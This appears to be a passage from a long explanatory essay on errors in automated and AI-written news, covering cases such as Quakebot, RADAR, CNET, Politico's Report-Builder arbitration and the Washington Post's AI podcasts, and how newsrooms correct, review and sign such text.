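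The Times could have stopped this story, without delaying any true ones, by having Quakebot reject alerts with a date in the future. Quakebot could also have compared the email with the agency's website, where the earthquake never appeared. *Automated Content Production* attributes the error to the use of one data source with nothing to check it against, and describes an earlier case in which Quakebot reported a "ghost" earthquake that was really an echo of aftershocks in Japan. The Times updated that post and published a second story explaining how ghost earthquakes get into the data.

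### One template, 250 wrong stories

Quakebot writes one story about each earthquake, while RADAR, a British service that localizes news stories, generates about 250 from each template, so a single fault in a template can spread to all of them.

A typical RADAR story began "Department for Transport data shows 18 people were killed" on the roads of Shropshire in 2017, and went on to say that 162 were seriously injured. If the template's writer had mixed up two columns of the government's table, the story would have reported 162 deaths and 18 serious injuries. The same mistake would have appeared in the stories for every other area, making 250 wrong stories in all.

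This is a shared-cause error, in which one fault in the data, the template or the model appears in many texts at once. The number of stories makes it alarming, but it is unusually easy to deal with. One complaint from Shropshire would be enough to expose the fault everywhere. The author would change the template once, rerun the data and have 250 correct stories within minutes. A newspaper whose reporters had made 250 separate mistakes would have to find each of them.

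Correcting the template does not correct the stories that newspapers have already published. Local papers edit the stories RADAR supplies to different degrees, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Boosting local news with data journalism and automation* (2019). Print papers rewrote about half of the stories and websites about one in five. The newspaper chain JPI Media published 95 percent of them with only minor changes and a local headline, so it could have replaced a faulty story with the corrected version almost as easily as RADAR produced it. The Midlands News Association, by contrast, used RADAR's figure for calls to a health service helpline as the basis for a whole page on the pressures facing the service. If that figure had been wrong, someone at the paper would have had to rethink the page, because a corrected story from RADAR could not have replaced it.

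RADAR checked about one story in ten by hand. That is plenty for a fault that affects all 250 versions, since any of the 25 checked stories would show it. It is much less reliable for a fault that appears only in unusual places, such as areas where nobody died. If 5 of the 250 stories are wrong and an editor picks 25 at random, the chance that all five escape is

(225/250) × (224/249) × (223/248) × (222/247) × (221/246) ≈ 0.59

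or nearly three in five. An editor who knows the template can do better by picking the odd cases on purpose: the area with no deaths, the area with one, the area whose figures are missing. Scott Klein of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that once generated 52,000 stories about schools, made the same point about the limits of reading samples: "Editing one narrative does not mean you've edited them all."

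### Errors that differ from text to text

A language model can make the same kind of mistake as Quakebot and leave far less to repair. Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news* describes a community, already anxious about flooding, where residents read on the website Prism News that the rain had killed one of their neighbors. The death had happened in a different flood in a different year. Another news outlet, Source New Mexico, reported the mistake. Prism says AI writes and publishes its stories without human input, though its parent company says that people supervise the operation as a whole.

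Both systems presented an old disaster as a new one. In the earthquake case, engineers traced the error to a date conversion and could change the code that performed it. Prism's staff could delete the false sentence, but a language model has no rule for flood deaths that they could rewrite. They could give the model only articles from the past week, instruct it to check dates, or have somebody read the stories before publication. Any of these would make a similar error less likely but not impossible, and the model might next get a name or a sum of money wrong.

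If a language model wrote RADAR's 250 stories and got 5 of them wrong, an editor who checked 25 would have the same three-in-five chance of missing all the errors. If the editor did find an error in a templated story, they could see which rule had failed and list the other four areas where it applied. With a language model, the first error might be an invented quotation, and finding it wouldn't help the editor find a wrong date in another story or a missing "alleged" in a third. The only sure way to find the rest is to read every story, which is why CNET had to audit its AI-drafted articles one at a time.

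Errors by language models can also share a cause. If a newsroom gives a model the same mistaken document a hundred times, the model may well repeat the mistake every time, and correcting the document will help. A badly worded prompt or a new version of the model can make errors more frequent in everything it writes, but the newsroom can't tell from that cause alone which texts contain them.

### What a full correction includes

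AP's notice on Liedtke's Netflix story is a good example of an ordinary correction. It begins with the word "Correction", gives the story's date, states the mistake about the split, supplies the right date and reprints the whole story. It omits how Liedtke made the mistake, which few readers would want to know.

With automated text they have more reason to ask. Someone who learns that a program confused old shares with new ones can tell that AP's stories about other companies with recent splits may be wrong too. A full correction of automated text therefore has five parts:

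- a notice that readers of the text will see
- a statement of what was wrong, with the right information
- the cause of the error
- the repair of the system, or whatever else will keep the error from recurring
- an effort to reach the people who received the false text, if possible by the route it took to them.

News organizations can easily neglect to tell people who saw the original error. A note under an article reaches only people who open the article again, and hardly anybody rereads an earnings report. In May 2015, seismologists at the U.S. Geological Survey deleted several phantom earthquakes from its systems soon after they appeared, one set within 15 minutes. But a fault in the distribution software kept the deletions from going out by email, so subscribers still had false alerts in their inboxes after the website was corrected. The agency treated this as a separate failure and repaired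 that software too.

By this standard the Los Angeles Times did well in 2017. It put notices on the article, said that the earthquake had happened in 1925, explained the cause in increasing detail over the next day and tweeted the correction to the followers who had received the false tweet. The USGS made the repair. AP did less well with its automated Netflix story, at least in public. Ferrara told Splinter that "any time there's an error we fix it", and most websites that carried the story, including those of the Los Angeles Times and CNBC, soon showed the right forecast. But Splinter mentions no correction notice, only changes to the text. An investor who sold Netflix shares after reading "miss" could have returned to the page, found "beat" and wondered whether he had misread it.

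Minor errors don't need all five parts. If Klackspark credits a goal in a sixth-division match to the wrong player, the name needs correcting, but nobody needs an account of the database. Every error calls for a notice and the correct information. The cause and the repair matter when the same fault could affect other texts. Reaching people matters in proportion to what they might do because of the error, such as sell shares or run out of a building.

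### Four later cases

In August 2023, the American newspaper chain Gannett was testing software from Lede AI that turned high school sports scores into short match reports. One report in the Columbus Dispatch, a Gannett paper in Ohio, had placeholders where the names of the two teams' mascots should have been, and it spread quickly on social media. This probably happened because a cell in the data was empty and the template had no rule for empty cells. CNN reported that Gannett paused the experiment in every market that had been using the software. The company also added notes to several stories, saying that it had updated them to correct "errors in coding, programming or style". That description covers nearly any fault in automated text, so a reader who saw only the corrected version could not tell whether the original had the wrong score or just awkward wording.

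In January 2025, Bloomberg began putting short AI-written summaries above its articles. By the end of March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to The New York Times. Bloomberg responded that 99 percent of its AI summaries met its editorial standards and that its journalists could remove any that did not. Three dozen is 1 percent of 3,600, or about fifty summaries a day over those ten weeks or so. If Bloomberg published more than that, some of the substandard 1 percent went uncorrected, although many of those may have been clumsy rather than false. In its response, Bloomberg gave no cause for the failures. The only cause may have been that a language model wrote the summaries, in which case the power to remove bad ones helps clean up errors but does little to prevent them.

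In May 2026, The New York Times corrected an article that quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of the Canadian opposition, as saying something he had never said. An AI tool had summarized his views, and the article presented the summary as his words, according to *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such incidents in the trade magazine Press Gazette. Tracing every quotation to a recording, a transcript or a reporter's notes would have caught the error. The newspaper's strict warning to freelancers that same month did not address it, because a staff member had written the article.

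In the latest case, the Washington Sun found in December 2026 that "a number of recent stories" had broken its rule against using AI to write or edit articles, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*. It took some down and edited others to remove "any suspected AI-generated content". It replaced at least one article entirely with an editor's note. It said it had taken steps to prevent a repetition but did not specify them.

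The Sun's statement is about a broken rule, but readers are more likely to care about the facts. An article can be accurate or false whether or not it follows a policy on AI. Readers who had relied on one of the stories learned from the statement that software may have written part of it, but not whether anything in it was untrue.

| Part of a full correction | Gannett, 2023 | Bloomberg, 2025 | New York Times, 2026 | Washington Sun, 2026 |
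|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes, on several stories | Yes, for at least three dozen summaries | Yes | A general statement and at least one editor's note |
| What was wrong | Only in vague terms | Yes, where it issued a correction | Yes, a false quotation | The breach of policy, but no factual errors |
| Cause | "Coding, programming or style" | No explanation in its public answer | An AI summary treated as a quotation | Use of AI against the rules |
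| Repair | Paused the system | Journalists can remove summaries | A warning to freelancers, which did not cover staff | Unspecified "steps" |
| Means of reaching readers | Notes on the stories | Corrections to the articles | Correction to the article | Public statement |

None of the four responses matches the Los Angeles Times's response to its earthquake error. The New York Times came closest in addressing the error itself, and Gannett did the most to prevent further errors. The three later cases involve language models or other generative tools, whose errors a newsroom often can't trace to a faulty rule. This excuses some vagueness about the cause, but not about what was wrong, which an editor can establish by reading the article.

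### Deleting stories and pausing systems

Deleting a false story is the quickest response, and sometimes the right one, since a false earthquake alert can frighten new readers for as long as it stays up. The Los Angeles Times deleted its tweet for this reason, then told its followers what it had deleted and why. When a news organization deletes a story without explanation, people who read it go on believing it. If they return to check, they find an empty page or an error message and can't tell why the story is gone. Others who quoted the story have no warning that they should correct their own work.

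Some publishers acknowledge that they have removed an article but explain very little. Tobitt's list includes a Guardian page that gives only "editorial reasons" for an article's removal, while the Australian website Crikey published a piece on why it had retracted an article written with AI help. A publisher may have legal reasons for keeping a notice short, particularly if repeating an accusation from the article would do more harm. Even then, it can usually say that the article made a false claim about a person and that it has withdrawn the claim.

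Silent deletion also destroys the evidence of how often a system fails. AP's editors said that automation had reduced their errors, and Bloomberg gave a success rate of 99 percent. Outsiders can test such statements only if the errors remain on record. The USGS publishes a list of its serious false alarms since 2010, with their causes where known. The list shows that large distant earthquakes caused false alarms twice in 2012, twice in 2015 and again in 2020. News organizations that publish automated text could keep a similar list with little effort, though it would embarrass them and make competitors without one look more reliable than they are.

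A reporter who discovers a mistake will normally stop and think before writing the next story, but a faulty template system keeps publishing until somebody switches it off, even if staff delete the story with the error. If staff don't know the cause, they can't tell which later stories will be wrong, so the safest course is to pause the system, as Gannett did. With a template, they can then find and fix the fault, test the new version on the old data, and restart with some confidence that the error is gone.

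Pausing all automated stories can be excessive when the fault affects only some of them. Only AP's earnings stories about companies with recent share splits were at risk of the Netflix error, so AP could have held those back and published the rest. The Norwegian News Agency built a similar limit into its automated football reports from the start. If something exceptional happened in a match, the system was not to write about it at all. Somebody still has to recognize the exception, and the people who wrote the rules may not have anticipated it.

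Pausing a system helps less when it uses a language model. Staff may find no single fault to repair, and the same model will make errors at about the same rate when they restart it. A pause is useful if they change something in the meantime, for example by narrowing the material the model may use or by testing another model on the articles where the first one failed. They can also restart the system but require an editor to review, before publication, summaries that used to go straight to readers.

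## Human review before publication

Requiring an editor to approve each text protects readers only if the editor checks its claims. In May 2026 the Telegraph, a British newspaper, published a story about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping that contained a stray paragraph, apparently left over from a chatbot's reply, offering two more subheadings to "maintain that authoritative, broadsheet pace". *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists similar leftovers at Marie Claire Australia and on Bristol Live's Facebook page. Anyone who had read these texts to the end would have noticed them. Marie Claire's publisher nevertheless said that the reporter had not breached its AI policy, which allowed the use of AI to refine wording.

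Leftovers like these embarrass a newspaper but don't mislead readers. A wrong figure does more harm and is harder to spot because it looks like a correct one.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a language model receives the row of data on Halden Tools and writes, "Halden Tools' profit rose to $4.1 million in the second quarter, beating analysts' forecast of $3.6 million." A reviewer looks for each claim in the source. The profit, the quarter and the forecast are all in the row, but there is no earlier profit to compare with, so "rose" has no support. The reviewer then goes through the source to check whether the draft leaves out anything important. If the source is a press release, the reviewer may also have to check the release against an independent source.

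Human review takes time and knowledge of the subject. An editor unfamiliar with share splits could have checked AP's automated Netflix story against its source data, found that the numbers matched, and approved a false headline.

The reviewer also needs the power to stop publication, not just correct the draft, even when a launch date or traffic target depends on the text. American journalists' unions demanded this power in December 2025 as part of their News Not Slop campaign. The NewsGuild wrote that journalists "must have the final say in published work" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*). European Union rules on labelling AI-written text also depend on whether a human review was substantive.

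Copy-editing is a different job from fact-checking. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) starts from the premise that a text can have almost no grammatical errors and still be wrong. It used published corrections to study which factual errors survive in text that people wrote and proofread well. The premise applies even more to a language model's drafts, which are nearly always grammatical.

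An editor who approves a template checks its sentences and rules, but not the data that will later fill it. Approving a prompt for a language model covers even less, since the editor has not seen any of the sentences. Sampling after publication can show how often a system fails and whether a fault recurs, but by then readers already have the text. By this standard, AP was doing human review in 2014 when it compared each earnings story with the company's press release, but not when it later made spot checks.

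### CNET's finance explainers

CNET, an American technology site, had human editors work on all its AI-drafted articles and still had to correct more than half of them. In November 2022, its personal finance team, CNET Money, began testing what CNET called "an internally designed AI engine" to write basic explainers. Editors outlined each story, the engine drafted it, and the editors then expanded and edited the draft before publishing. The team published 77 stories this way, about 1 percent of everything published on the site in that period.

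Readers of CNET's AI-assisted stories had to click on the byline, "CNET Money Staff", to learn that software had been involved, as PBS later reported. After other publications noticed, Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, explained the test in an article on January 12, 2023. She said that an editor with expertise in the topic reviewed and fact-checked the stories. According to InsideHook's *CNET's AI-Assisted Articles Are Making Big Mistakes*, CNET published an explainer on compound interest that same day and added a major correction on January 16. The explainer had said that $10,000 in a savings account paying 3 percent would earn $10,300 in the first year, instead of $300.

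CNET then audited all 77 stories. Guglielmo wrote that a small number needed substantial correction and that several had minor problems, including incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* noted that she gave no total, but reporters counted correction notices on 41 stories. Talking Biz News, citing an investigation by The Verge, listed some of the titles, such as "How Much Should You Keep in a CD?" A handful of the notices said that CNET had replaced phrases that were "not entirely original", so some of the 41 stories may not have contained a false statement.

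Even so, the count gives a rough idea of how much the editors missed. If all 77 drafts were faulty when they reached an editor, faults remained in 41 of them, or 53 percent. If fewer drafts were faulty, the editors missed a larger share. The share could be lower only if the editors, who added text of their own, introduced some of the faults.

CNET paused the tool, moved the disclosure to where readers could see it, changed the byline to "CNET Money" and named the editor who had reviewed each story. It also began developing automatic citations and links for data and quotations. In June 2023 it adopted a policy barring stories produced entirely by an AI tool, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023). That rule would not have prevented the errors, because editors had outlined and edited all 77 stories. The citations would address the problem more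 directly by giving editors something to check the draft against.

### Why editors overlook errors in a fluent draft

Overwork could explain CNET's errors only in part. CNET published seventy-seven stories in about ten weeks, or roughly one a day, but Fogden (2023) reported in *CNET Publishes AI-Written Articles* that the pace sometimes reached twelve posts a day. An editor might well have rushed on those days.

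The way CNET divided the work probably mattered more. An editor can check a summary against the original article, but the engine wrote explainers from an outline, so an editor who doubted a sentence had to research it from scratch. The editors had also planned the stories themselves. A draft that follows the reviewer's own outline and covers all the expected points looks finished, so the reviewer's attention turns to the prose. Anyone who does the sum can easily see the error about compound interest, but little prompts an editor to do it when the sentence reads smoothly and contains roughly the expected numbers.

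Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Experience doesn't seem to protect journalists from it. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper NRC who later ran the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini to summarize reports for his blog on journalism. An NRC reporter found quotations that could not be verified in 15 of his 53 posts. Vandermeersch explained that he had worked from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate". He had used them as a source when he needed to check them against the reports.

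In a similar case in May 2026, a journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarize experts' comments from an earlier Berlingske article. The tool never received the article and made up the summary. Anyone who had compared the summary with the article would have seen that they did not match.

Employers can make this worse by vouching for the tool. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), the newspaper chain McClatchy tells its journalists that its AI system, which turns existing stories into new versions, "does not add, change, or invent facts". Nobody can guarantee that of a language model. An editor who believes the claim has no reason to look for invented facts, and a skeptical editor may find it hard to justify the time to check.

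A reviewer can check every fact in a draft and still miss copied material. In January 2026 The New York Times published a book review by a freelancer whose AI tool had added material from a Guardian review of the same book. The borrowed details could all have been accurate, so comparing the draft with the book would not have exposed the copying. CNET had a plagiarism checker that was supposed to catch such passages, but in a handful of stories the editor had not used it properly or the tool had failed to detect the copying.

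Cases like these show how review fails but not how often, because errors that editors catch go unreported. They also don't show that people would have done better without AI. *To Err Is Human* (2025) examined 60 published research papers on AI, written by specialists, and confirmed 263 mistakes, an average of more than four per paper.

The researchers found those mistakes with an AI checker. It flagged 316 passages, and people who examined each one agreed that 83 percent were genuine mistakes. To find out what it missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in papers and ran it again. It found 60 percent of them, doing best on mathematics and formulas (67 percent) and worse on ordinary text (56 percent). Newer models may well do better, and news stories are shorter and simpler than research papers. Such a checker would be useful in a newsroom as a supplement to human review, since even a 60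 percent chance of catching an error is worth having. It would do harm if editors skipped their own check because the software found nothing.

### How volume can cancel better accuracy

The number of false texts that a newsroom publishes depends on three quantities:

texts with errors after review = texts × share of drafts with an error × share of those errors that review misses

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. They assume for simplicity that a faulty draft has only one error.

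| | Old model | Better model, more texts | Better model, more texts, hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts a week | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Drafts with an error | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Errors that review misses | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| False texts published | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Share of published texts that are false | 2% | 0.8% | 2% |

The better model makes less than half as many errors per draft, but the newsroom uses it to publish five times as much, so the number of false texts doubles. To stay at two false texts a week, the newsroom would need the model's error rate to fall to 2 percent.

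The last column is more realistic if the newsroom hires nobody. One editor working 40 hours a week can spend 24 minutes on each of 100 texts. With 500 texts, the editor has less than 5 minutes for each and will miss more errors. In this example, the extra misses cancel out the model's improvement. Each text is as likely to be false as before, so publishing five times as many texts produces five times as many false ones.

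Someone who reads a single article cares about the share of articles with errors, and that reader is better off in the middle column. The number of errors matters more to the people the articles are about, because each error leaves someone with a false statement to get corrected. Publishing more articles also provides a larger amount of accurate news, which may be worth some additional errors if they are mild, as with Klackspark's football reports.

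Nick Lichtenberg of Fortune wrote more stories in six months than any of his colleagues did in a year, according to the profile that Slashdot quoted. On the day he published seven, an eight-hour shift would have given him just under 70 minutes per story to choose the subject, prompt, edit and check. That may be enough for a short piece based on one press release, but it would not be enough for a story with several sources who disagree.

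### Politico's contract and its two AI tools

At Politico, an American political news company, the dispute was over text that nobody reviewed. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication, E&E News, belong to a union called the PEN Guild, which ratified its first contract with the company in 2024. The contract required management to give 60 days' notice, and bargain in good faith, before introducing AI tools that would materially affect the journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any use of AI in newsgathering to be "in compliance with POLITICO's standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight", as quoted in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025).

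Politico used AI to produce running summaries of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that autumn. The union filed its first grievance in August, alleging that one of these Live Summaries used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and misattributed political actions. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations*, the company then quietly removed errors without following its usual correction procedure.

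The other tool, Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with the company Capitol AI for subscribers to Politico Pro, its expensive service for policy professionals. A subscriber could ask a question and receive a report of about 500 words that no editor saw. The report drew on Politico's archive and included a headline and citations to its reporters' articles.

Staff tested the tool by inventing two organizations, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, and asking what they were lobbying Congress about. Its answer described the basket weavers as worried about a data privacy proposal and the plumbers as supporters of the No Tax on Tips Act. The proposal and the act were real, and the answer included a citation. The question had assumed that the groups existed, and the model generated positions such groups might hold. Another report from the tool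 described the overturning of Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court's abortion rights decision, as a possibility, although Politico had broken the news that it was coming and the court had overturned the decision in 2022.

The two sides went to arbitration, in which a neutral person hears a dispute and makes a binding decision. At the hearing on July 11, 2025, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, was asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles. He said that the information "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no", according to Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*. He argued that Report-Builder was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. MediaPost quoted a shorter version: "I would not publish this as an article because it's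 not an article."

Politico also said that subscribers requested a customizable summary of its journalism more than any other feature. It compared the tool to a search engine for its archive and told users emphatically that the tool was still in testing. Its product team had also fixed some of the errors that journalists reported, including the one about Roe v. Wade.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. According to the union's summary, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had given no proper notice of either tool and no opportunity to bargain. The summary also says he found that the company had posted the Live Summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing, outside its normal publishing system, and left factual errors uncorrected, and that Report-Builder produced "glaring errors" that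 would not meet newsroom standards. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quoted him describing some of Report-Builder's output as "erroneous and even absurd".

These accounts come mostly from the winning side. MediaPost's account differs on one point, describing LETO, the tool behind the summaries, as subject to editorial control. Perhaps editors had authority over LETO but no chance to read the summaries before they were published. The main facts are less open to doubt. Schatz had confirmed that editors did not review Report-Builder's output, and Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision.

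In 2026 POLITICO agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. But that November it was testing a service that makes its energy journalism available inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, as Editor & Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools* reported. With this service, another company's model writes the answer.

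Schatz's main argument was circular. Politico had a duty to have people oversee its use of AI, and he argued that newsroom standards did not apply because that oversight was absent. By that reasoning, any publisher could escape its standards by giving a tool to the engineering department. Subscribers received a written report on politics, under Politico's name and citing its reporters, whether or not the tool was called a product.

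The comparison with a search engine is better but also fails, because Report-Builder wrote new sentences. A search engine for the archive would have returned articles that editors had checked, or nothing in the case of the basket weavers. Policy professionals can follow a citation and read the original, much as traders can open a company's earnings release, but they paid for reports so that they would not have to read all the articles. A citation attached to an invented lobbying campaign gives them false confidence.

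The ruling has limits as a precedent. The arbitrator was interpreting one contract, so a publisher whose staff have no such clause could release the same tools. He also wrote that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", but he was judging tools from 2024 and early 2025, and current models make fewer errors. But the contract's requirements did not depend on the error rate, so even a more accurate Report-Builder would have needed notice and human oversight.

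### Two decisions to release

In December 2025 the Washington Post released Your Personal Podcast, a feature in its mobile app that generates podcasts with AI. Users chose the topics, length and AI hosts, and software turned the paper's articles into a script. Each listener could receive a different episode, and no newsroom has enough editors to review them all in advance, so testing before the launch was the only practical check on the scripts.

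The Post tested the scripts before release, and most failed. *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025) reports that testers rated scripts as publishable or not in three rounds, and between 68 and 84 percent failed. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so these rates don't show that most scripts contained falsehoods. But even if half of the failures were only precautionary, about a third of the scripts in the best round would still have been unfit to publish. The internal review also concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team recommended release anyway, with a label that warned of errors, and said it would work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

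Tani (2025) reports in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that within 48 hours, Post staff had found invented and misattributed quotations in the podcasts, and episodes that presented a source's opinion as the paper's position. Karen Pensiero, the Post's head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wrote that if the paper were serious, it would pull the tool immediately. The Post kept the podcasts going. A spokesperson told TheWrap that this was how companies build digital products, and that the podcast was clearly labelled as a beta, an unfinished version on trial (*Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*).

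Releasing a product early and fixing problems as users find them is reasonable when users can notice the problems, as they can with a button that sometimes doesn't work. Listeners can't tell from the audio that a quotation is invented, and a warning that the product may contain errors doesn't help them work out which sentence to doubt. The Post's testers could compare the scripts with the articles, and apparently had enough time to do so, but they had no power to stop the release. Their work informed a decision that other people made.

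The Daily Beast, an American political tabloid, tried something much smaller in 2026, using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, which it calls cheats. In its public code on AI, the publication promises human involvement "at every step from conception to completion and publication", training for the journalists involved, and rigorous fact-checking before publication. Arana (2026) reported in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite these safeguards.

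One error is weak evidence of how good the review was, since people also make mistakes in 150-word summaries. The task was a sensible choice because an editor can check 150 words against a news story in a few minutes, and every reader gets the same text, so a correction appears on the same page as the mistake. Such summaries are at least as suitable for human review as any other AI-written text, but the Beast's experience suggests that editors should still expect some errors to reach readers.

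### Who is to blame for an error that a person approved

When a named person approves a text, it is easy to argue that the text is reliable and that the approver is to blame for any errors.

CNET's errors show that an editor's approval does not guarantee a reliable text, since an editor had approved all 77 of its explainers. Approval is evidence of reliability only if the reviewers are known to catch most errors, and few newsrooms have measured how many theirs catch. They could do so with the method of *To Err Is Human*, by planting known errors in some drafts, counting how many the editors find, and removing the rest before publication. If an editor finds nine out of ten in a quiet week and five out of ten in a busy one, the workload is probably affecting the review.

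The part about blame is more persuasive. The New York Times corrected its false quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre more than two weeks after publication, and wrote, "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned." That is right, because the article attributed the words to a particular speech in March, and looking up a speech is ordinary work for a political reporter. Anyone who quotes a speaker is vouching that the speaker said those words. Vandermeersch has even less excuse, because he was writing his own blog and says he noticed in late 2025 that two posts contained fabricated quotations but did not correct them.

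Employers have generally acted on this view. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from a fellowship, Berlingske suspended its journalist, and the Times stopped working with the freelance reviewer. The news site Mediaite suspended Colby Hall after fake quotations appeared in his newsletter about other media newsletters, according to Semafor's *Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors*. The threat of suspension gives writers a reason to check.

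But it works only on people who have the means to check. The editor in the invented example has 500 texts a week and less than 5 minutes for each. The employer chose that number and knew, or could have worked out, that a person at that pace would miss many errors. Disciplining the editor for one of them doesn't reduce the workload, so the next editor will miss about as many. An employer who sets an impossible workload, or who tells staff that the tool does not invent facts, shares the blame for the errors they miss and in many cases deserves most of it.

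An editor in that position is still partly to blame. Someone who approves a text without reading it falsely tells colleagues that it has been reviewed, and could instead say that the work is impossible. How much to expect of the editor depends on what happens to people who say so. An editor who can hold back 300 of the 500 texts and keep the job is responsible for approving them unread, but one who would be fired for refusing has no real power to reject a text.

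A fair inquiry would therefore examine whether this reviewer could have caught this error with the sources, time and authority available. The reviewer could almost certainly have caught the Poilievre quotation, but the same question applies to the editors who handled the article, whom the Times's note does not mention. Wired, a technology magazine, gave a fuller account after it published a story in May 2025 that a supposed freelancer had fabricated with AI. The freelancer had deceived Wired, but the magazine was responsible for skipping its own checks. It acknowledged that the story "did not go through a proper fact-check process" and that no senior editor had given it the second edit that first-time contributors should generally get.

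## Editorial responsibility, bylines and disclosure

Editorial responsibility means that a publisher has to answer for what it prints, even when everyone involved has done the job badly. Wired, for example, answered for a story that nobody on its staff had written and that its editors had not properly checked. This responsibility is easy to confuse with human review, authorship (gathering the facts and writing the sentences), and disclosure (telling readers how the publisher produced a text).

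Suppose a reporter phones Halden Tools about its quarterly profit, a language model turns the reporter's notes into a story, and an editor checks the story against the notes. The reporter and the model share the authorship, the editor does the review, and the newspaper has editorial responsibility. If the story runs without being reviewed, the newspaper is just as responsible for it. Adding a line saying that AI helped write the story would tell readers more about it, but the newspaper would still be responsible for any errors.

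The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as "effective control" over the selection and organization of what a media company publishes, whether or not national law makes the company liable (quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, 2026). By this definition, a website that lets a language model publish unread articles is responsible for them, because it chose to let the model publish and can stop it at any time.

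### Four ways to sign automated text

Readers rarely know how a newsroom divides its work, so they mostly use the byline to decide whom to hold accountable. A publisher can credit automated text to a reporter, a desk, a brand or the software, or run it without a byline.

Readers who see a reporter's name will assume that the reporter did the reporting and can vouch for the facts. That is fair if the reporter supplied the material and read the final version, but some reporters have objected to lending their names at all. In October 2026, unionized journalists at two Ohio newspapers owned by USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, withheld their bylines over concerns about one of the company's AI tools, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). Elsewhere, a leader at a newspaper company reportedly said that if reporters had no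 contractual right to remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name", according to Pearl's blog post *A Newspaper Is Allegedly Slapping Humans’ Names on AI Stories*, so a byline under such a policy may show only that the reporter had no right to remove it.

Some publishers have run articles under the bylines of people who don't exist. According to Tobitt's account of an investigation by the technology site Futurism, Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, admitted that before May 2026 its bylines "did not identify real people" and that some of the biographies listed false credentials. Readers had nobody to send complaints about those articles to.

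A byline on an opinion article has a different purpose, because the writer is vouching mainly for a view. In August 2026 the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI, without disclosure, to write an article for The Wall Street Journal. "My name is on the piece. It's my message," he said. The paper's opinion editor agreed, saying nobody could doubt that the article was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Less than two weeks earlier, the Financial Times had put a notice on a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to condense a longer draft, and the newspaper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. Druckenmiller's defence works for the opinions, which are his even if AI chose the words, but not for any facts the AI may have supplied, which he would need to have checked.

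A byline that names a desk or brand directs complaints to the publisher, which can act on them. It suits work that several people share, but no individual publicly vouches for the text's accuracy. Brown Brothers Media now signs collective work with names such as "VegOut Editorial Team", and Futurism found that signature on personal essays, which are supposed to describe one person's experience.

Naming the software may send readers to the wrong company. The note on AP's Apple story in 2015 credited the text to Automated Insights, which could not correct a story on AP's wire. AP later put its own name first. Fortune (2023) reported that a basketball preview from November 2023 ended with "The Associated Press created this story", followed by credits for the suppliers of the technology and the data. The newer wording gives the same information about the software and makes clear that AP is responsible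 for the story.

An unsigned text gives the reader only the publication's name. Newspapers have long printed short items this way, and it causes little trouble if the publication is easy to contact. But without a note about the software, readers will probably assume a person wrote the item.

| Signature | Example | Whom readers are likely to hold to account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's name | A story drafted by AI from a reporter's notes | The reporter | The reporter may not have read it |
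| Desk or brand | "VegOut Editorial Team" | The publisher | No individual vouches for it |
| Software's name | AP's Apple story, 2015 | The software company | The company cannot correct it |
| No name | A short unsigned item | The publisher | Readers may assume a person wrote it |

The most useful credit would name the publisher and the editor who approved the text, and mention the software separately. CNET came close on its second attempt, which used "CNET Money" as the byline and named the reviewing editor.

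### Cleveland.com's rewrite desk

In January 2026 Cleveland.com, the website of Ohio's largest newspaper, the Plain Dealer, set up a desk that uses a language model to write up the news that reporters gather. The idea comes from the old rewrite desks, where journalists took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into prose. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that the editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" and hired Joshua Newman, who works with a version of ChatGPT provided by the paper's owner, Advance Local.

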